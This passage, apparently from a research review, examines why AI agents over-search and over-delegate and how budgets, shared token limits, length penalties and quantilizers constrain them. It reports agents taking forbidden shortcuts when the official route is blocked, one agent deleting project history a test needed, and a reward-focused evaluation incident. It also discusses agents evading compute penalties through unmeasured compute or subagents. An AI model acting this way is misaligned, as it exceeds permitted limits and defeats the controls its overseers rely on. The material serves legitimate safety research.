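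Long practice doesn't guarantee a habit either. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) report in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that five attempts to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what they needed all failed.

### How the predictions compare with the evidence

The best evidence for habit comes from searches that had stopped helping. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang and colleagues) found that most agents kept using a broken tool after judging its results useless. It also compared decisions at the same step of different runs. An agent that acts on accumulating evidence should stop more often when every result so far was useless than when an earlier one had helped, but the four open models stopped 2 to 11 percentage points less often. Some of that difference could be sensible, because an agent with one useful result has more to base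 an answer on. A separate analysis of the smaller models allowed for this and still found that further useless results did not make them more likely to stop.

These agents also acted against their own estimates. Zhang and colleagues asked them how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. If it had been pursuing the task goal using those estimates, it would have answered much more often. However, the estimates may have been just text that the model produced when asked, with no effect on its decisions.

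Some agents did better when they had a slower backup tool. Two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by its fourth action. In the same situation, one model can therefore seem to pursue the task goal while another seems to act out of habit.

*Sophrosyne* (2026) reports that agents exploring databases make up to 65% more exploratory calls than the correct query requires, and that this hardly changes at the highest reasoning effort. The paper describes this as an inherent tendency of each model. However, its baseline counts only the tables that turned out to matter. An agent cannot know in advance which tables those are, so some of the extra calls may be reasonable.

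No one has yet run an experiment that declares a result sufficient and then offers a capable agent more compute. Studies of reasoning models are a partial substitute. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, in five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. The model might still have been unsure then, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found that a model's internal activity often contains information about whether an intermediate answer is correct. They trained a small classifier to detect this information and ended the reasoning when the classifier gave a high probability that the answer was correct, saving up to 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy.

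Agents can also keep doing extra checks when these do not help. Across 468 combinations of a model and a task, Sun and colleagues found more checking at the highest effort level than at the lowest, but the extra work did not always change the result. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort but failed at maximum effort, where it checked its work more but also deleted part of the project's history that the final test required. These results are more consistent with a habit of checking than with an accurate judgment of what the task needs. They provide little evidence about a goal of optimizing harder, since repeating a finished calculation hardly increases optimization strength.

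The evidence on resources suggests task goals more than a goal of optimizing harder. The agents studied by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues seldom took a permitted shortcut that was useless, but took forbidden ones much more often when the official route was blocked. In the July 2026 incident, most of the written reasons that Wijk and colleagues examined concerned passing the evaluation. Agents that overlooked a working server also do not seem to have been trying to collect all the compute they could. If they had a goal of optimizing harder, it was too weak to make them explore, or they did not recognize the opportunity.

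The results on prices are the least consistent. The small models that ignored a stated price until their deadline behaved as one would expect if they were following a habit. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have treated the price more as a cue to answer than as a cost to weigh against the evidence. Orchestrators rewarded for low cost in training used fewer tokens, but the training could have changed a habit, a goal or both.

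Habits and task goals explain the reported behaviour without a goal of optimizing harder, but the experiments cannot rule out such a goal, especially in leading models on long tasks. It is also hard to tell a habit from a task goal combined with poor judgment, because the two can look the same. If the task is open-ended, such as getting the highest possible score, it is hard to tell a task goal from a goal of optimizing harder, because both favour continuing for as long as the score might improve.

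### Looking for the reason inside the agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two reasons to look beyond behaviour. An agent may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well because that serves the goal. The researchers therefore combine behavioural tests with *probes*, simple models used to look for information in a network's activity.

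Reading an agent's written reasoning is easier but can mislead. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the open models' written thoughts agreed with their separately recorded judgments 87–96% of the time. Someone who read only those thoughts would have expected the agents to stop using the broken tool, but they kept using it.

Probes can mislead too, because a network may contain information that it does not use. In the Sokoban network, one probe predicted the player's future movements fairly well, but changing the activity it read produced the corresponding change in the network's actions only 7% of the time, compared with 49% for the probe that predicted box movements. To show convincingly that an agent has a goal of optimizing harder, researchers would have to find a representation of more search or compute as a desired result, then show that changing it changes how much the agent searches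 across unrelated tasks. None of the studies described here attempted this.

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment for separating habits from goals in AI agents, and researchers could adapt it to search. They would train two copies of an agent on tasks where starting subagents helps, one copy briefly and the other at length. They would then teach both copies that extra subagents no longer have any value, and test them without feedback. If only the copy trained at length kept starting subagents, while still knowing what the subagents achieved, that would suggest a habit.

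Because agents can solve a simple task in many ways, Schulz and Scheuber rely more on an intervention inside the network. Researchers would silence the pathway that links the cue to the action and see whether the agent then responds to the new value. They would first have to find that pathway, which may be impossible in a large language model.

They also suggest a control called a *told copy*, which reads a description of the training but doesn't undergo it. If the told copy starts as many subagents as the trained agent, the result could come from predicting how such an agent would act, and the training may have added nothing. Rewards can also strengthen a character that the model learned from text. For example, after one model was rewarded for bad advice, its reasoning more often mentioned DAN, a rule-breaking character from attempts to defeat safety training. An agent might similarly be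 playing a tireless assistant. To test this, researchers could ask an untrained copy to play the same character and see whether it searches as much.

### Why the reason matters for the remedy

If an agent searches too much out of habit, its developers can change the training or interrupt the habit from outside. *SAAS* (2026) lists several methods that reduce the reward for unnecessary tool calls, and others that use the model's activity to detect whether it already knows enough. Explaining the situation to the agent may do little. For the agents with a broken search tool, putting the stopping rule in the instructions worked less well than having the scaffold enforce it.

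An agent with a task goal should respond to better information about the task. Its user can say what result would be enough, state the real cost of compute and accept a report that the task is impossible. Suppressing the agent's usual way of searching would be less effective, because the goal would still give it a reason to find another. In Veedrac's story, the developer forbids the model from calling itself, and it immediately proposes calling a different model.

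An agent with a goal of optimizing harder would still have a reason to search after finding a good enough result, even if it faced a penalty that accurately reflected the resources it used. Its developers would have to change that goal and, until they were confident they had, keep the agent away from resources it could use to search. Penalizing measured compute might only teach the agent to use compute that its developers can't measure.

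## Limits on effort when an agent can delegate

Developers can limit how much an agent searches without knowing why it searches. The simplest limit is a cap on each agent's tokens or steps. But an agent that can start subagents can stay within its own cap while the group does far more work than that cap would allow a single agent.

Suppose each agent may use 50,000 tokens and start b subagents, each of which may start b more, and so on for d levels. The total number of agents is

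1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

With b = 10 and d = 3, there are 1,111 agents. Together they can use about 56 million tokens without any of them exceeding its cap. The last column below shows the average number of tokens per agent if they all shared one million tokens.

| Levels of subagents | Agents | Total tokens at 50,000 each | Average share of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
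| 1 | 11 | 550,000 | 90,900 |
| 2 | 111 | 5.55 million | 9,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 55.55 million | 900 |

Adding another level of delegation makes the total effort allowed about ten times larger if each agent has its own cap. If the agents share one budget, the total stays the same and the average share falls to about a tenth of what it was.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) show in *Recursive Agent Optimization* that a cap on each agent may be a poor guide to what the whole system can do. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to start copies of itself, with limits on the number of levels of copies and on the steps each agent could take. In one experiment, agents had to craft items from ingredients that often needed crafting first, and each agent could hold only 8,000 tokens of text at a time. A model trained to work alone under this limit solved 24% of the tasks and none of the hardest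 ones. The model trained to start copies solved 95% overall and 88% of the hardest.

### A budget that subagents share

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give a simple rule for sharing a budget. An agent's subagents together may receive no more than the agent has:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R_parent

If every agent follows this rule and draws on the same budget for its own work, the whole tree cannot use more than the first agent's starting budget, whatever the tree's shape. A hard limit on the number of subagents also bounds the total, but Wang points out in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) that it can suppress useful exploration. A shared budget lets the agents choose between a few long searches and many short ones.

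Ye and Tan tested the rule with a team of three agents that researched 50 topics on a budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. No allocation broke the rule, but one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The system counts the tokens used in a model call only when the call ends, so a single call can exceed the allowance. In a large tree, many agents could exceed their allowances at once.

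Subagents that run at the same time can also overspend because of ordinary programming mistakes. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 110 public reports about budget problems in agent software, of which 63 were confirmed cases of overspending and 11 involved delegation. Khan reproduced the delegation problem with three subagents that each made one model call costing 23 units:

| How the subagents shared the budget | Budget | Subagents that ran | Spent | Runs over budget |
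|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter, checked before each call and updated after it | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter, with the cost reserved before each call | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares, fixed in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares, fixed in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

In the first row, all three subagents saw that money was left before any of them had recorded its spending. The safe methods reserved 31 units per call in case it cost more than expected. As a result, they refused work that the budget could have covered, since two calls would have cost only 46 units. (The 30 runs of each method were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works, not how common it is.)

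In a separate test, Khan found that step or turn limits in three popular frameworks did not keep spending within a budget, because the cost of a step varies.

A lost message can also cause agents to exceed a shared limit. Suppose an orchestrator may buy two traffic reports and gives each of two subagents permission to buy one. The first subagent sends its order but gets no reply, so the orchestrator assumes the order failed and transfers the permission to the second subagent, which buys two reports. Then the first order goes through, bringing the total to three. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, analyse a case like this and recommend keeping the money reserved until the order's outcome is certain. Their method preserves the budget under stated assumptions, but some of the money may stay reserved permanently.

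### Time limits

A time limit bounds how long a task takes, but not how many agents work on it at once. Gandhi and colleagues compared single agents with agents that could delegate, in a version of the crafting experiment with much more room for text. On hard tasks that both kinds solved, the single agent averaged 252 steps and 180 seconds, while the agents that could delegate averaged 694 steps but only 73 seconds. A two-minute limit would tend to stop the single agent but let the group finish, even though the group does nearly three times as much work. Kimi K2.5's limit on critical steps also leaves the number of agents working at once unrestricted.

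Time limits can also prevent agents from finishing. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three settings. In one, with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. In another, with 90 seconds and medium reasoning effort, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. The time limit and reasoning effort changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

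### Penalties for long reasoning

Training can make an agent less inclined to use its whole budget. In a common method, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct answer of l tokens earns

1 − γl

where γ is a small number that sets the penalty for each token. Suppose γ is 0.00001. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with 5,000 tokens, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If 20,000 tokens would raise its success rate to 90%, the average reward would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training then favours the shorter reasoning, even though it fails twice as often.

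Experiments show that this risk is real. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often makes results worse. According to *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025), the penalty can dominate training, and accuracy then gradually falls. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model's ability. On easy school mathematics, however, a 7-billion-parameter model could shorten its reasoning by 90% and still answer correctly.

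*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) helps explain why the results vary. In its experiments, reasoning length mattered mainly for questions that a model answered correctly in 25–75% of attempts. Accuracy on these questions peaked near the average length of the correct answers and fell when reasoning was much shorter or longer. Rewarding a particular length could also backfire, producing longer answers or endless repetition.

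Gentler methods have worked better. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes ThinkPrune, which cuts off training answers at a maximum length and gradually lowers that maximum. A cut-off answer usually gets no reward, so the model learns to finish sooner, with little loss of performance. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys other methods that adjust the penalty to the model's current accuracy or limit the reward for short answers early in training.

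If an agent can delegate, a penalty on its own tokens may encourage it to start subagents. It could replace 15,000 tokens of reasoning with a 200-token instruction, and its measured token use would fall even if the subagent used 50,000. This could easily happen under instructions like those in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which give the agent its remaining token budget after each step but count only the tokens it writes, not replies from the environment. If a scaffold treated subagents as tools under the same rule, their tokens would not count either.

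### Penalties for the whole group

A better penalty counts the work of every agent on the team. The reward in *RCR-Router* (2025) subtracts weighted amounts for the whole team's tokens and delay, much as Ruan and colleagues' objective for orchestrators subtracts cost from success. The weights still determine how much extra work an improvement can justify, and the details of the cost term also matter. *COLLATOR* (2026) gives the orchestrator a bonus for low token use that shrinks only between a lower and an upper bound, so tokens beyond the upper bound do not reduce it further. The cost reward in Liu and colleagues' *E3-ORCH* only compares alternatives with one another, so it still rewards the least wasteful one when all of them are wasteful.

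Rewards for delegating well can encourage unnecessary delegation. Gandhi and colleagues gave an agent a bonus of 0.4 for each subagent that succeeded, compared with a reward of 1 for completing its own task, so twenty trivial subtasks could earn a bonus of 8. The model learned to start more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps. Training stayed stable when the bonus depended on the share of subagents that succeeded. Twenty successes then earn no more than one success, but there is still no penalty for starting extra subagents.

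Even a good penalty changes only what an agent tends to do. In a simple model that Wang uses for agents with permission to take risky actions, if each agent starts m others on average and m is below 1, the expected total is

1 / (1 − m)

The same arithmetic applies to subagents in general. The average tree has 10 agents if m is 0.9, and 20 if training leaves m at 0.95. Individual trees can be much larger than the average. If m is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit unless something else stops the tree from growing.

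Current models differ widely in how often they delegate. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting tasks, found that Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and a large Qwen model did so in 12–13% of runs and averaged 0.2 to 0.4. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better results.

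### Learning when to stop

Zhang found no method for teaching teams of agents when to stop, and suggested adding a "stop" action and rewarding the result minus its cost. Later work adopted parts of this idea.

In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator chooses whether to call another agent or stop, and it receives a reward for the task when it stops. If that reward depends only on the quality of the result, the orchestrator has a reason to stop early only when another call might make the result worse.

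*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate small controller instead. On the training questions, the team of agents always finishes its planned work, so the researchers can check whether stopping at each earlier point would have saved time without losing accuracy. The controller learns to predict this from the team's progress, the agreement among its answers and the difficulty of the question. However, the controller weighs delay, and many agents working at once can use a lot of compute without adding much delay.

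### Telling the agent what is enough

A user can also limit effort by stating what result is sufficient. As with other bounded goals, this limits how much effort the agent spends after reaching that result, but not how much it spends getting there.

Ye and Tan tested a quality threshold on 24 tasks of writing urgent messages in a crisis. Agents with a threshold and a limit on revisions used 23% fewer tokens than agents with neither, and the quality of their work was statistically indistinguishable. One of the unrestricted agents kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything. The experiment introduced the threshold and the revision limit together, so the savings may have come mainly from the limit.

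### How much a tight limit loses

Ye and Tan also had pairs of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems. When the agents were limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and told how much remained, they used 90% fewer tokens on average than with six rounds and no token limit. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference of five problems. The drop was not statistically significant, but a real loss could easily go undetected in a study this small.

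On some tasks, delegating helps little when the agents must share a budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with several working in sequence on questions that require combining facts. With a budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens for each side, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 55.1% correctly as a single agent and 50.7% as a team. With 100 tokens, the team led by 46.2% to 33.3%, but it also wrote nearly four times as many words outside its reasoning, and the budget did not count those words.

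Other tasks need far more search. When Gandhi and colleagues tested agents on difficult research questions, the ability to delegate raised the success rate from 24% to 40%. On questions that both kinds of agent answered, agents that could delegate averaged 121 steps, while single agents averaged 5. A limit of 20 steps would have prevented much of this unnecessary work, but it might also have prevented the additional successes.

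Starting with a small budget and keeping some in reserve can ease this conflict. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% and reclaiming what finished agents did not use. If subagents can ask for more steps, as in Feng and colleagues' system, the total stays bounded only if those steps come from the shared budget.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer limits how strongly an agent selects among actions rather than how much compute it uses. It picks an action at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of normal actions.

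The actions in that top fraction have a total base probability of q. The quantilizer keeps their relative probabilities, so it divides each one by q to make them add up to 1. It never picks the actions outside the fraction. For an action with base probability p, therefore,

P(quantilizer picks the action) ≤ p/q

If p is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the bound is 1%, however highly the action ranks. Choosing the best of 100 random draws has the same bound, since 100 × 0.0001 is also 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base distribution to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it uses a lot of computation for the advantage it brings.

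The bound p/q is useless once p is as large as q, because it is then at least 1. Many agents already start subagents that often. If the base distribution is a policy that delegates in 12% of runs (p = 0.12) and q is 0.01, the bound is 12, so the quantilizer could delegate every time. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

The bound might still prevent an agent from starting 1,000 subagents at once, if that decision is rare enough. But agents can build a tree of that size through ordinary decisions alone. If starting ten subagents is ordinary, the first agent can start ten, each of those can start ten more, and each of the resulting hundred can do the same, for a total of 1,111 agents.

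Applying the quantilizer to whole runs would address this, because p would then be the probability that an ordinary run grows so large. However, picking from the top 1% would mean generating or predicting about a hundred whole runs, which could use more compute than the limit saves. Basing the quantilizer instead on people who plan routes without AI agents would keep p low, but the quantilizer would then rarely delegate, even when a task needed it.
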